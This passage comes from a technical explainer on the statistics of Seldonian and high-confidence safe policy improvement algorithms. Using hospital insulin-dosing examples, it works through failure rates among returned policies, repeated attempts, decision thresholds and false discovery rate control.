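The left side is the odds that the policy is unsafe. *Decision curve analysis revisited* presents the same kind of rule for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. The doctor should treat if the odds of disease exceed the loss from treating a healthy person divided by the benefit from treating a sick one.

For the hospitals, the rule gives these limits:

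| Unsafe candidates | Odds of unsafe to safe among returned policies | Deploy if the loss is less than |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 to 1 | 0.58 times the benefit |
| 50% | 0.19 to 1 | 5.2 times the benefit |
| 10% | 0.021 to 1 | 47 times the benefit |

The unsafe policies in this example are only just below the threshold, so the loss has to come from crossing it at all, for instance because that breaks a regulation.

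The rule also shows what ratio of loss to benefit a fixed limit implies. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a patient who wants treatment whenever the risk of disease is at least 5% considers leaving the disease untreated 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. Similarly, a hospital that deploys a policy only if its probability of being unsafe is below 5% treats the loss as 19 times the benefit. That could be reasonable for insulin, since Thomas and colleagues note that policies that make hypoglycemia more common could triple the five-year mortality rate. It would be very cautious for an app that sends text messages.

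Thomas and colleagues might reject this kind of comparison. They write in the 2019 supplement that their framework is for problems in which at least one constraint is strictly more important than the others, and that the insulin constraint should not be "sacrificed or traded-off" against the objective. But choosing any δ above zero means accepting some risk of an unsafe policy in exchange for the chance of a better one. If no benefit could justify that risk, the only acceptable algorithm would be one that always returns NSF.

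When harm depends on how unsafe a policy is, deploying can be worthwhile even if the failure rate is high. In the earlier model where candidates' safety margins vary continuously, 21% of returned policies are unsafe. On average, these fall short of the threshold by 0.4 standard errors, while the safe ones exceed it by about 0.9. If the threshold is the baseline's performance and only performance matters, the total gain from deploying the safe policies is almost eight times the total loss from deploying the unsafe ones.

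### The same rule before the data arrive

It might seem that someone who plans before the data arrive should use the failure rate per run instead. Suppose the plan is to deploy any policy that the algorithm returns. It brings the benefit with probability s and the loss with probability u, and changes nothing after NSF, so its expected value is

s × benefit − u × loss

The plan's expected value is positive exactly when u/s is less than benefit/loss. The odds that a returned policy is unsafe are also u/s, so the planner and the holder of a returned policy reach the same decision. NSF runs bring the expected value closer to zero but don't change its sign.

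The two rates seem to conflict only if someone treats a cap on harm as a comparison of harm with benefit. When 90% of candidates are unsafe, the hospitals' failure rate per run is 4.5%, which is within the cap of 5%. But if an unsafe policy does as much harm as a safe one does good, the hospitals would do better overall to keep their baselines, because 45 lose and only 26 gain. An algorithm can also exceed the cap and still be worth using. If it returns a safe policy in 90% of runs and an unsafe one in 6%, it is worthwhile as long as the loss from an unsafe policy is less than 15 times the benefit from a safe one.

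The guarantee can help with the comparison, because u is at most δ. The plan is certain to be worthwhile if

s > δ × loss / benefit

If δ = 0.05 and the loss from an unsafe policy is five times the benefit of a safe one, more than 25% of runs must return a safe policy to be sure that the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss. The guarantee doesn't show whether that many do.

Some planners need both the comparison and the cap. An insurer with limited reserves, for example, has to know that its business is profitable on average and that it can afford the claims.

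### Running the algorithm until it returns a policy

A hospital that gets NSF may collect new records and try again. Suppose it uses entirely fresh data each time and continues until it gets a policy. It ends up with an unsafe policy if the first attempt returns one, or if the second does after one NSF, and so on. The total probability is

u + nu + n²u + … = u / (1 − n) = u / (s + u)

This is the failure rate among returned policies. Every attempt satisfies the guarantee, but the hospital's overall risk is no longer u.

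At a single hypothetical hospital, 90% of training sets lead to a candidate policy just below the safety threshold, and the other 10% lead to one that is one standard error above it.

| Attempts allowed | Ends with an unsafe policy | Ends with a safe policy | Ends with no policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 2.6% | 92.9% |
| 10 | 33% | 19% | 48% |
| 20 | 49% | 28% | 23% |
| 40 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
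| No limit | 63% | 37% | 0% |

*Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's upper bound on the probability of at least one unsafe policy in k attempts from 2δ to min(1, kδ). With δ = 0.05 and ten attempts, the corrected bound is 50%.

Repeated attempts are even riskier across a group of hospitals that differ from one another. Suppose that every candidate is just below the safety threshold at 900 hospitals and safe by one standard error at 100 others. After one attempt each, 63% of the returned policies are unsafe. After up to ten attempts each, about 361 of the 900 hospitals and 95 of the 100 have a policy, and 79% of these policies are unsafe. If every hospital continues until it gets a policy, 90% are unsafe, the same as without testing.

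### What else a deployer knows

A deployer can usually see by how much the policy passed, and a narrow pass is weaker evidence of safety than a clear one.

Let z be the number of standard errors by which the test average exceeds the threshold. A candidate passes if z is at least 1.645. In the two-type example with 90% unsafe candidates, z follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 for the unsafe candidates and 1 for the safe ones. Dividing the first density by the second gives e^(0.5 − z), and there are nine unsafe candidates for every safe one, so

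odds that the policy is unsafe = 9 × e^(0.5 − z)

| What the deployer knows | Probability that the policy is unsafe |
|---|---|
| The algorithm returned it | 63% |
| It passed with z = 1.7 | 73% |
| It passed with z = 2.7 | 50% |
| It passed with z = 3.5 | 31% |

If the loss equals the benefit, a hospital should deploy the policy only if z is above about 2.7. The 1,000 hospitals would then deploy about three unsafe policies and four or five safe ones, a small net gain. Deploying all 71 would produce 19 more losses than gains.

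The failure rate among returned policies therefore suits people who know only that the algorithm returned a policy, such as an insurer that charges every hospital the same premium or a patient who hears that the clinic has a new dosing rule. It is not the best figure for someone who can see the test result.

Other information can also change the odds, such as the results of similar hospitals that have already used their new policies.

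These probabilities depend heavily on the assumed share of unsafe candidates. If that share is 50% instead of 90%, a policy that passes with z = 1.7 has a 23% chance of being unsafe, not 73%. The deployer's figure is a Bayesian probability that a particular policy is unsafe, given the data and a prior, whereas δ is a frequentist error rate for the procedure over many data sets.

### When keeping the baseline is costly

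The hospitals lose the benefit of every safe candidate the test rejects. When only 10% of their candidates are unsafe, the algorithm returns 234 safe policies and 5 unsafe ones but rejects about 666 safe candidates. If the loss from an unsafe policy is less than about seven times the benefit of a safe one, the hospitals would do better to adopt every candidate without testing.

The Seldonian constraint doesn't count these missed benefits. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), by contrast, models a regulator who chooses the significance level by weighing approvals of ineffective products against rejections of effective ones.

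Counting NSF as safe is most misleading when the baseline is harmful. Suppose the required performance is 0.60, but every hospital's baseline performs at 0.50. If 90% of candidates are unsafe, 929 hospitals keep their substandard baseline and 45 adopt a policy just below 0.60. So 97% of hospitals remain below the standard, although the failure rate per run is only 4.5%. The 45 "unsafe" policies are still much better than the baselines they replace. If performance is all that matters, those hospitals should deploy them, and neither failure rate is a good guide.

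A constraint that compares the new policy with the baseline avoids this problem, but it can hide how bad the baseline is. Suppose the current dosing rule leads to hypoglycemia on 30% of days. NSF counts as safe because it makes nothing worse. If a safe new policy would lower the figure to 10%, a gain of 20 percentage points, and an unsafe one would raise it to 32%, a loss of 2, deploying the new policy is worthwhile as long as the odds that it is unsafe are below 10 to 1. Even a 63% chance that it is unsafe would be acceptable.

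Sometimes there is no baseline to keep, or too little data for any candidate to pass. Thomas and colleagues argue in the 2019 supplement that a lack of data is no reason to use methods without guarantees. They do mention a weaker standard, under which an algorithm may return a solution unless the available data are enough to show with high confidence that it is unsafe. In the hospital example, the algorithm would reject a candidate only if z were below −1.645. A barely unsafe candidate would then pass 95% of the time, and if 90% of candidates were unsafe, about 90% of the returned policies would be unsafe too.

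Thomas and colleagues conclude that these weaker algorithms do not offer satisfying guarantees. The algorithms can still screen out the worst candidates when doing nothing is not an option. A candidate three standard errors below the threshold would pass only 9% of the time.

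## Lowering the rate for a single deployment

In the 1,000-hospital example, 900 candidates are just below the safety threshold and 100 are one standard error above it. The algorithm returns 45 unsafe policies and 26 safe ones, so 63% of the returned policies are unsafe. According to the odds formula, this rate falls if fewer candidates are unsafe, if unsafe candidates pass less often, or if safe candidates pass more often.

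### A smaller δ

With δ = 0.01, a candidate's estimate has to be 2.33 standard errors above the threshold instead of 1.645. Borderline unsafe candidates pass 1% of the time instead of 5%, but safe candidates also pass less often, 9% of the time instead of 26%. The hospitals get about nine unsafe policies and nine safe ones, and 49% of the returned policies are unsafe. With δ = 0.001, they get about one unsafe policy and two safe ones, and 33% are unsafe.

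Cutting δ to a fiftieth therefore only halves the rate, and it costs the hospitals 24 of their 26 safe policies. To reach 5% this way, δ would have to be about 1 in 40 million, and the algorithm would return a policy about once in two million runs. (The normal model is only rough that far into the tails.)

These calculations keep the candidates the same. In practice, a smaller δ may also change the candidates, because the search uses δ to predict which policies will pass.

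### More data

With 1,600 test records instead of 400, the standard error halves to 0.0125. The safe candidates, whose true performance is 0.625, are now two standard errors above the threshold and pass 64% of the time. The borderline unsafe ones still pass 5% of the time, because their safety margin is zero whatever the standard error. The hospitals get 45 unsafe policies and 64 safe ones, so 41% of the policies they get are unsafe.

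Even perfect power would leave 45 unsafe policies against 100 safe ones, or 31%. A smaller δ lowers this limit, so the two measures work much better together than separately:

| Test records | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 63% | 49% | 33% |
| 1,600 | 41% | 19% | 6% |
| 6,400 | 31% | 9% | 1% |

With 1,600 records and δ = 0.001, the algorithm still returns only about 14 of the 100 safe candidates. With 6,400 records it returns about 82.

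Halving the standard deviation per record reduces the noise in an estimate as much as collecting four times as many records. *CSPI-MT* reduces the noise by combining importance weights with a regression model that predicts outcomes. With an error limit of 5%, its two algorithms found a passing policy more than twice as often as the t-test version of the 2015 algorithm in two simulations, and 50% more often on data from a French job-search programme. The simulations used a regression model of the correct form, which may explain why the gain was larger there.

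The policy that produced the records also matters. The iterative version of the 2015 algorithm uses each new policy as soon as it accepts it, so later records come from better policies. On Mountain Car, it reached an average performance between 0.7 and 0.86 after 200 records, compared with about 0.6 for a single run on 200 records from the initial policy. Thomas and colleagues explain that records from good policies give tighter lower bounds for even better policies.

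### Candidates that are unsafe by a fixed amount

The 31% limit holds if the unsafe candidates stay just below the threshold as the data grow. If they instead fall short by a fixed amount, for example because all 900 have a true performance of 0.575, enough data will exclude them.

| Test records | Probability that an unsafe candidate passes | Failure rate among returned policies |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.4% | 12% |
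| 1,600 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 6,400 | less than one in 100 million | close to zero |

A smaller shortfall takes more records to detect. A candidate with a true performance of 0.599 still passes 3.6% of the time with 6,400 records, and this rate falls to 0.4% only with about 250,000 records.

Real candidates probably fall short by varying amounts. In the earlier model where safety margins follow a normal distribution, 21% of returned policies are unsafe. Testing the same candidates on four times as many records would lower this to about 6%.

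However, the candidates may change, because the search also gets more data. If improving the objective reduces safety, the best policy that meets the constraint is often right at the threshold. With more data, the search may then pick candidates closer to the threshold, where testing helps least. UMass Amherst reports a related problem. A simple prediction of the test's result can work well when the objective and the constraints agree, but it tends to be overconfident when they conflict.

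### How the search picks a candidate

The search predicts the result of the safety test from the average and standard deviation of the training records and the number of test records. UMass Amherst's tutorial *Candidate Selection* turns this prediction into a score that a general-purpose optimizer can maximize. A solution predicted to pass is scored by its estimated performance. Any other solution scores −100,000 minus the sum of its predicted upper bounds on g that are above zero. For example, two solutions with predicted bounds of 0.3 and 0.1 would score −100,000.3 and −100,000.1, which steers the optimizer towards the second, since it is closer to passing.

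This search sends the best solution it finds to the safety test even if none looks likely to pass. An algorithm could instead return NSF without running the test. This would keep the guarantee and leave the test data unused for a later attempt.

The main difficulty is still that some unsafe policies look good by luck. Suppose a hospital's search compares 50 policies just below the threshold of 0.60 with one safe policy at 0.65, and picks the one with the highest training average. With 100 training records the standard error is 0.05, and if the errors are independent, the luckiest of the 50 unsafe policies will have a training average of about 0.71. The search picks the safe policy only 13% of the time. The next table shows the effect of more data, with δ = 0.05.

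| Training records | Test records | Share of candidates that are unsafe | Failure rate among returned policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 87% | 35% |
| 100 | 1,600 | 87% | 26% |
| 400 | 400 | 59% | 10% |
| 400 | 1,600 | 59% | 7% |

Here, 300 extra training records lower the rate far more than 1,200 extra test records.

The hospital could also split its 500 records evenly between training and testing, which lowers the failure rate among returned policies from 35% to 22% and raises the probability of returning the safe policy from 8% to 13%. An even split isn't always better, because the extra training records are more useful in the test when good candidates are easy to find. The 2015 algorithm uses four fifths of its records for the test, whereas Chittepu and colleagues, who had to train a language model, used 72,000 prompts for training and only 4,000 for the test. The user has to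 choose the split before seeing any test results.

### Making the search more careful

One remedy is to mix candidates with the baseline, as the 2015 algorithm does. To choose the proportions by cross-validation, it divides the training set into up to 20 parts, finds the best mixture using all parts but one, and scores that mixture on the part it left out. It repeats this for every part and keeps the proportions with the highest average score. On Mountain Car, this step reduced the number of records the concentration-inequality version needed to improve the policy from 900 to 400.

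Mixing helps most when each record contains many decisions. In the earlier example with ten decisions, the importance weights for always giving treatment A have a standard deviation of 32. A half-and-half mixture with the baseline gives A 75% of the time, and its weights have a standard deviation of 2.9. With one decision per record, mixing shrinks the expected difference from the baseline and the noise in that difference by the same factor, so a test that compares the two policies on the same records gives the same result with or without mixing.

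THEIA does not explicitly limit how far a new classifier can be from the current one. Weber and colleagues point out that a very different classifier has large importance weights and therefore a wide confidence interval, so the search tends to reject it anyway. Chittepu and colleagues directly penalize distance from a reference model.

Another remedy is to make the prediction more pessimistic. Doubling the predicted margin, as UMass Amherst does, makes both safe and borderline policies less likely to look good enough. In the hospital example, the safe policy, at 0.625, then looks good enough 13% of the time instead of 37%. But it becomes 2.5 times as likely as the borderline policy to look good enough, up from 1.8 times. Chittepu and colleagues go further and add two margins, one for the small batch of data in each training step, which they multiply by 4, and one for the size of the safety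 test, which they multiply by 2. They chose these multipliers because they balanced safety and helpfulness well in practice.

The search can also consider how likely each policy is to pass. The 2015 algorithm picks the policy with the best estimate among those it expects to pass. *CSPI-MT* multiplies each policy's estimated gain by its estimated probability of passing and picks the policy with the highest product. Suppose the baseline performs at 0.60. One policy has a training average of 0.68 and a predicted standard error in the test of 0.048, which gives it a 51% chance of passing. Another has an average of 0.66, a standard error of 0.025 and a 77% chance. The 2015 rule picks the first because its average is higher. The newer rule scores the first at 0.08 × 0.51 = 0.041 and the second at 0.06 × 0.77 = 0.046, so it picks the second.

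These probabilities are also estimated from the training data, so luck inflates them too. According to *CSPI-MT*, choosing a single candidate from a fifth of the data is unstable under any selection rule, so the paper's second algorithm tests several candidates. That algorithm starts with the policy most likely to pass and adds policies with larger estimated gains, as long as the predicted lower bounds, corrected for multiple tests, all stay above zero.

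Cho and colleagues' algorithm, SNPL, avoids the split. They report detection rates up to 300% higher than those of other methods on their text-message data. A higher detection rate lowers the failure rate among returned policies if the additional policies are mostly safe, as they were in those simulations.

### What the consistency theorems promise

Metevier and colleagues proved that RobinHood is consistent, which means that if a suitable solution exists, the probability of NSF goes to zero as the amount of data grows. Weber and colleagues extended the proof to THEIA. Their theorem is

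Pr(a(D) ≠ NSF and g(a(D)) ≤ 0) → 1 as the number of records goes to infinity

The theorem depends on four assumptions:

- The safety test is valid. With Hoeffding's inequality, each estimate of g must lie in a known range, and with the t-test, the average of the estimates must follow a normal distribution.
- The score that the search gives to models is piecewise smooth, so that, apart from some jumps, similar models get similar scores.
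- At least one model is safe with some room to spare. Its g must be below −ξ, where ξ is a small positive constant in the algorithm.
- A model's average loss on the training data converges to its true expected loss.

The old classifier must also have had some chance of making any prediction the new one might make. RobinHood's proof uses similar assumptions, with rewards in place of losses. It also requires that the fairness measure be a continuous function of the quantities the algorithm estimates, and that the confidence intervals for those quantities shrink to the true values.

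If the probability of NSF goes to zero, the return probability r goes to 1, so the bound δ/r on the failure rate among returned policies goes to δ. The theorem for THEIA implies more because it concerns s, the probability of returning a safe solution. If s goes to 1, then u and the failure rate among returned solutions both go to zero.

The constant ξ is what makes this possible. THEIA's search looks for models whose predicted upper bound on g is at most −ξ/4 instead of zero. With enough data, the predictions become accurate for all models at once, and the search stops choosing borderline ones. Its candidate is then safe by a fixed amount, and the test passes it with a probability that approaches 1. In the hospital example, by contrast, nine tenths of the candidates stay at the borderline forever, which is why the rate never falls below 31%. (The proof excludes models with g above −ξ/2, which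 doesn't match the −ξ/4 in the algorithm, but excluding only those above −ξ/8 would fix this step.)

The theorems don't give a failure rate for any particular number of records, because they include no rate of convergence. Suppose the only safe policy at a hospital has a true performance of 0.605, and ξ is smaller than 0.005. The third assumption then holds, but with 400 test records this policy passes only 7% of the time. The test needs about 62,000 records to pass this policy 80% of the time. With fewer records, unsafe candidates just below the threshold pass almost as often as the safe one.

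A user usually can't check the third assumption either, since they are often trying to find out whether a safe policy exists. If none exists, the theorem doesn't apply, and more data does not help.

### A second test on fresh data

A hospital that has received a policy can test it again on new records. If the policy is fixed beforehand, passing the second test multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by α/β again. With 400 new records at each of the 71 hospitals, about 2 of the 45 unsafe policies and about 7 of the 26 safe ones pass, so the failure rate falls from 63% to 25%. With 1,600 new records, about 17 of the safe policies pass, and the rate falls to 12%.

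| Further tests after the first | Unsafe policies left | Safe policies left | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 26 | 63% |
| One with 400 records | 2.2 | 6.7 | 25% |
| One with 1,600 records | 2.2 | 16.6 | 12% |
| Two with 400 records each | 0.1 | 1.7 | 6% |

The hospital should not add the old test records to the new ones. The policy passed on the old records, so if it is unsafe, they almost certainly make it look better than it is. If each hospital pooled its 400 old and 400 new records and used the usual cutoff, about 40% of the unsafe policies would pass again instead of 5%. The failure rate would then be 46% instead of 25%.

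A single larger test would use the records slightly better. With 800 records and δ = 0.0025 (0.05 × 0.05), it gives a rate of 22%. But all 1,000 hospitals would then have to collect 400 extra records each, whereas only 71 have to with a second test.

Estimates from new baseline records still require importance weights. A hospital could avoid the weights by trying the new policy on a few patients, which would make the estimate much less noisy if the policy is far from the baseline. In the example with ten decisions, a short trial of always giving A would immediately show that it works, which 400 baseline records almost never show. But the patients in the trial would receive a policy that may be unsafe, and at the 71 hospitals it would be more likely unsafe than safe.

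The second δ caps at 5% the probability that an unsafe policy passes the second test, so on average at most 5% of the 71 hospitals end up with an unsafe policy that has passed twice. It doesn't cap the failure rate among the policies that pass both tests. In the example, about 3% of the hospitals end up with such a policy, but only about nine policies pass both tests, and a quarter of those are unsafe. If all 71 policies had been unsafe, every policy that passed again would be unsafe too. The second test gives a better result than the first mainly because 63% of the policies that enter it are unsafe, compared with 90% for the first.

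### What to ask for before deploying

Someone who has to decide whether to use a returned policy should ask for five figures:

- **δ**, and whether the safety test meets it exactly or only approximately.
- **The return probability**, from many runs with the same amount of data.
- **The number of attempts**, including those that ended in NSF, and whether each attempt used fresh test data.
- **The test margin**, which is the number of standard errors z by which the policy's test average exceeded the threshold.
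- **The assumed share of unsafe candidates**, b, and the evidence for it.

The next table shows how the answer changes for one of the 71 hospitals as it learns more. Each row includes the information in the rows above it.

| What the hospital learns | Probability that its policy is unsafe |
|---|---|
| δ is 0.05 and 7.1% of runs return a policy | at most 70% |
| 90% of candidates are borderline unsafe, and the rest are safe by one standard error | 63% |
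| The policy passed with z = 2.7 | 50% |
| Nine earlier attempts at this hospital ended in NSF | 90% |

The last row applies if a hospital's candidates are either always unsafe or always safe. An unsafe candidate then fails the test 95% of the time and a safe one 74% of the time, so each NSF multiplies the odds that the hospital's candidates are unsafe by about 1.28, and nine multiply them by 9.4. A supplier that reports only the successful attempt omits this evidence.

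The share of unsafe candidates, b, is the hardest of the five figures to establish, and it has a large effect. If b were 50% instead of 90%, the figure in the third row would fall from 50% to 10%. A hospital without a reliable estimate can calculate how high b would have to be to change its decision. If an unsafe policy does as much harm as a safe one does good, deploying a policy that passed on the first attempt with z = 2.7 is worthwhile when b is below about 90%. If the harm is five times as large as the good, b has to be below about 64%.

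## Controlling the share of unsafe policies across many sites

A regulator who oversees many hospitals can compare the results of their safety tests before setting the standard for passing. Statisticians have studied this kind of problem for decades, mostly for scientists who test many hypotheses at once. Some of their methods limit the share of errors among the positive results.

### A returned policy as a rejected hypothesis

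A safety test is a statistical test of the hypothesis that a candidate policy is unsafe. The candidate passes when the test rejects this hypothesis, so a wrong rejection means that the algorithm returns an unsafe policy. The p-value is the smallest δ at which the candidate would pass. In the normal model, an estimate 1.645 standard errors above the threshold gives a p-value of 0.05, and an estimate 2.7 standard errors above it gives 0.0035.

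Suppose a group of hospitals gets R policies, of which V are unsafe. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, define the false discovery rate (FDR) as the expected value of V/R. They count V/R as zero when R is zero, because if no policies are returned, none can be unsafe.

With one hospital and one test, V/R is 1 if the algorithm returns an unsafe policy and 0 if it returns a safe policy or NSF, so the FDR equals u, the failure rate per run. Setting V/R to 0 when there are no rejections has the same effect as counting NSF as safe, so the Seldonian constraint limits this FDR to δ.

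For any number of tests,

FDR = Pr(R > 0) × (expected V/R when R > 0)

For one run, this is u = r × (u / r), and the last factor is the failure rate among returned policies.

Benjamini and Hochberg considered limiting the last factor but decided against it because if every hypothesis is true, every rejection is false, and the factor equals 1 for any test. The impossibility result for policies holds for the same reason. Limiting the expected V divided by the expected R doesn't help, because that ratio is also 1 when every hypothesis is true. The FDR can be limited in this case only because it includes the factor Pr(R > 0), which a strict procedure can make small.

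### The positive false discovery rate

In *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, Storey (2002) argues that people usually want the factor Benjamini and Hochberg set aside. He calls it the positive false discovery rate (pFDR) because it applies only when there is at least one positive finding. If a method limits the FDR to 5% and a rejection has occurred, the real limit is 5% divided by Pr(R > 0), which he calls "quite dangerous". This limit extends the bound δ/r from one test to a group.

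Storey (2003), in *The Positive False Discovery Rate*, cites a 1998 genetics study that confused the FDR with the pFDR. He gives the example of an FDR limit of 10% when there is only a 50% chance of any rejection, in which case the pFDR can be as high as 20%. He also rejects the original objection to the pFDR, arguing that the false discovery rate ought to be 1 when every null hypothesis is true.

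Storey proves that the pFDR has a simple form under a mixture model. Each hypothesis is true with the same probability π₀, independently of the others, and all the tests use the same cutoff and behave alike. Then, however many tests there are,

pFDR = Pr(hypothesis is true, given that the test rejected it) = π₀ × (type I error) / (π₀ × (type I error) + (1 − π₀) × power)

For safety tests, π₀ is b, the type I error is α and the power is β, so this is the earlier formula for the failure rate among returned policies. It doesn't depend on the number of tests because each rejected hypothesis has the same probability of being true, however many are rejected.

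The theorem treats the safety of each candidate as random. If the number of unsafe candidates is instead fixed, say at 900 of 1,000, the formula is only approximate, but Storey shows that the error approaches zero as the number of tests grows.

### Estimating the rate from the p-values

With many tests, it is possible to estimate π₀ from the p-values themselves. The p-values of borderline unsafe candidates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of safe candidates are mostly small. So the large p-values come mainly from unsafe candidates. Storey's 2002 estimate, with 0.5 as the dividing line, is

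estimated π₀ = (number of p-values above 0.5) / (0.5 × number of tests)

In the example with 900 borderline unsafe candidates and 100 that are safe by one standard error, about 450 unsafe and 16 safe candidates have p-values above 0.5. The estimated π₀ is 466/500, or 93%, close to the true 90%. Multiplying this by the bound δ/r, which is 70%, gives an estimated failure rate of 66% among returned policies, compared with a true rate of 63%. The regulator can make this estimate without follow-up data, but it needs the p-values of the runs that ended in NSF, which a single hospital does not have.

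The method tends to overestimate the failure rate, sometimes by a lot. In the earlier variant where the 900 unsafe candidates are spread over two standard errors below the threshold, most of their p-values are close to 1, and the estimated failure rate reaches 100%, although the true rate is 38%.

Storey also defines a q-value for each result, which is the lowest pFDR of any cutoff that the result would pass. In the original example, a hospital whose policy passed with z = 2.7 has a q-value of 41%, meaning that 41% of all policies that passed with z = 2.7 or more are unsafe. The hospital's own policy has a 50% chance of being unsafe, because its z is the lowest in that group.

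### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Each of the 1,000 hospitals keeps its own FDR at or below 5%. But the group almost always gets at least one policy, so Pr(R > 0) is close to 1, and the group's FDR is about 63%. To limit the group's FDR, the regulator has to consider the tests together.

Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure does this for any chosen limit q:

1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
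2. Give the p-value with rank i a cutoff of i × q / (number of tests).
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its cutoff.
4. Reject the hypothesis with that rank and all those with smaller p-values.

In an example with ten hospitals and q = 0.05, the first p-value corresponds to z = 3.1 under the normal model and the sixth to z = 1.7.

| Rank | p-value | Cutoff | Passes if tested alone at δ = 0.05 | Passes the procedure |
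|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.025 | yes | no |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.030 | yes | no |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.050 | no | no |

The procedure returns four policies, compared with six from separate tests. The third hospital's policy passes even though its p-value is above its cutoff, because the fourth hospital's p-value is below its own cutoff. Dividing δ by ten, the standard correction for multiple tests, would return only the first two policies.

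Benjamini and Hochberg show that the procedure picks the largest common cutoff at which the maximum expected number of unsafe policies, divided by the number of policies that pass, is within the limit. If every hospital tested at 0.019, the expected number of unsafe policies would be at most 10 × 0.019 = 0.19. Four policies pass at that cutoff, and 0.19/4 is 4.75%, which is within the limit. At a cutoff of 0.042, six policies pass, but 0.42/6 is 7%, which exceeds the limit.

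The paper's example is a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. Of 15 comparisons, nine had p-values below 0.05. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by 15 leaves three significant results, and the new procedure adds a fourth, a reduction in deaths with a p-value of 0.0095.

How many safe policies the procedure fails to return depends on the candidates. In the earlier group, 500 hospitals have candidates just below the threshold and 500 have candidates that are safe by two standard errors. Separate tests at 0.05 return 25 unsafe policies and 319 safe ones, so 7% are unsafe. The procedure returns about 5 unsafe policies and 181 safe ones, so 2.5% are unsafe. This is half the permitted 5% because the procedure is designed to keep within the limit even if all the candidates are unsafe, and here only half are. A regulator who knew that half were unsafe could set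 q to 10%, which would return about 14 unsafe policies and 269 safe ones. Storey's methods gain power in the same way, using the estimated π₀.

### What the procedure assumes about dependence

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. Hospitals meet this assumption if they test their candidates on records from different patients. The assumption fails if, for example, several hospitals compare their candidates with the same estimate of a shared baseline, because if that estimate is too low by chance, every candidate looks better than it is.

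Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher test statistic for any true null hypothesis must not make high values of the others less likely. Their examples include comparing many treatments with a single control, which has the same structure as the shared baseline case.

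For other kinds of dependence, q is divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. With ten hospitals this sum is 2.93, so the cutoffs start at 0.0017 and rise by 0.0017 at each step. Only the first of the ten policies passes.

A newer version of the procedure uses e-values instead of p-values and allows any dependence between the tests. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true, so large values are evidence against it. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this version to language models that search for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models. Without a correction, between 40% and 95% of the patterns that the search methods reported were false. The e-value procedure reduced this to around the target of 10%, but the methods found 36%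 fewer true patterns on average. If the regulator converted the ten hospitals' p-values with the formula in that paper, none of the ten policies would pass the basic version of the procedure.

### What a regulator gets, and what one hospital gets

A regulator who controls the false discovery rate (FDR) limits the share of passing policies that are unsafe, averaged over many groups of hospitals. The share in a particular group can be higher. If four policies pass in a group, for example, the unsafe share can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

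Even the average can mislead if the procedure rarely returns any policies, because the FDR counts groups with no returned policies as zeros. In the group of 1,000 hospitals with 90% unsafe candidates, the procedure has an FDR of 4.5%, but it returns no policies in about 77% of such groups. In the other 23%, about a fifth of the returned policies are unsafe on average (0.045/0.23). Storey makes a similar point about 1,000 tests with an FDR limit of 5%. He writes that the limit is clearly a good choice if the procedure rejects 100 hypotheses, but a less useful one if it rejects two.

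The procedure is less useful to a single hospital, because whether its policy passes depends on the other hospitals' p-values. If the fourth p-value had been 0.021 instead of 0.019, only the first two policies would have passed. The third hospital would have lost its policy even though its own patients and data were the same.

Adding easy cases to the group has the opposite effect. Suppose a supplier adds ten policies that are obviously safe, with p-values close to zero. There are now 20 tests, and the cutoffs rise in steps of 0.0025. The fifth hospital's p-value of 0.034 moves to rank 15, where the cutoff is 0.0375, so its policy passes. The FDR is still within 5%, but the extra policies allow others to pass on weaker evidence. A regulator therefore has to decide which tests belong together before it sees the results.

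Benjamini and Yekutieli note that limiting the FDR within each of several groups of tests also limits it to the same level for all the groups combined, provided that the groups are large and don't consist only of true null hypotheses. A hospital that runs only one test doesn't meet the first condition, and if its candidate policy is unsafe, it doesn't meet the second either.

### Inference after selection

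Selective inference is the branch of statistics that deals with questions the analyst chose after looking at data. One of its error rates is the false coverage rate, which Benjamini and Yekutieli defined in 2005. When an analyst selects some quantities and reports a confidence interval for each, the false coverage rate is the expected share of those intervals that miss the true value. As with the FDR, the share is defined as zero when the analyst selects nothing.

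The 2015 algorithm selects policies by their 95% lower bounds, which makes wrong bounds more common among returned policies than among all candidates. In the group with 90% unsafe candidates, 5% of the 1,000 bounds, or 50, are above the candidate's true performance. All 50 belong to the 71 returned policies, because a bound that is too high lets an unsafe candidate pass. So the bounds are wrong for all 45 unsafe policies and 5 of the 26 safe ones, or 70% of the returned policies.

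To reduce this share to 5%, the regulator could recompute the bounds with an error rate of 0.05 × 71/1,000, or 0.355%. On average, about 3.6 of the 1,000 bounds would then be too high, which is 5% of 71. The new bounds are 2.69 standard errors below the estimates instead of 1.645. For a policy that passed with z = 1.7, the new bound is about one standard error below the safety threshold, so it no longer supports the claim that the policy is safe.

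Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, propose limiting the selective type I error, the probability that a test rejects a true hypothesis, given that the analyst chose to test it. In their example, scientists measure many effects with a standard error of 1 and test only those with estimates above 1 or below −1. The usual cutoff of 1.96 then gives an error rate of 16% among the true hypotheses they test, and a cutoff of 2.41 lowers it to 5%.

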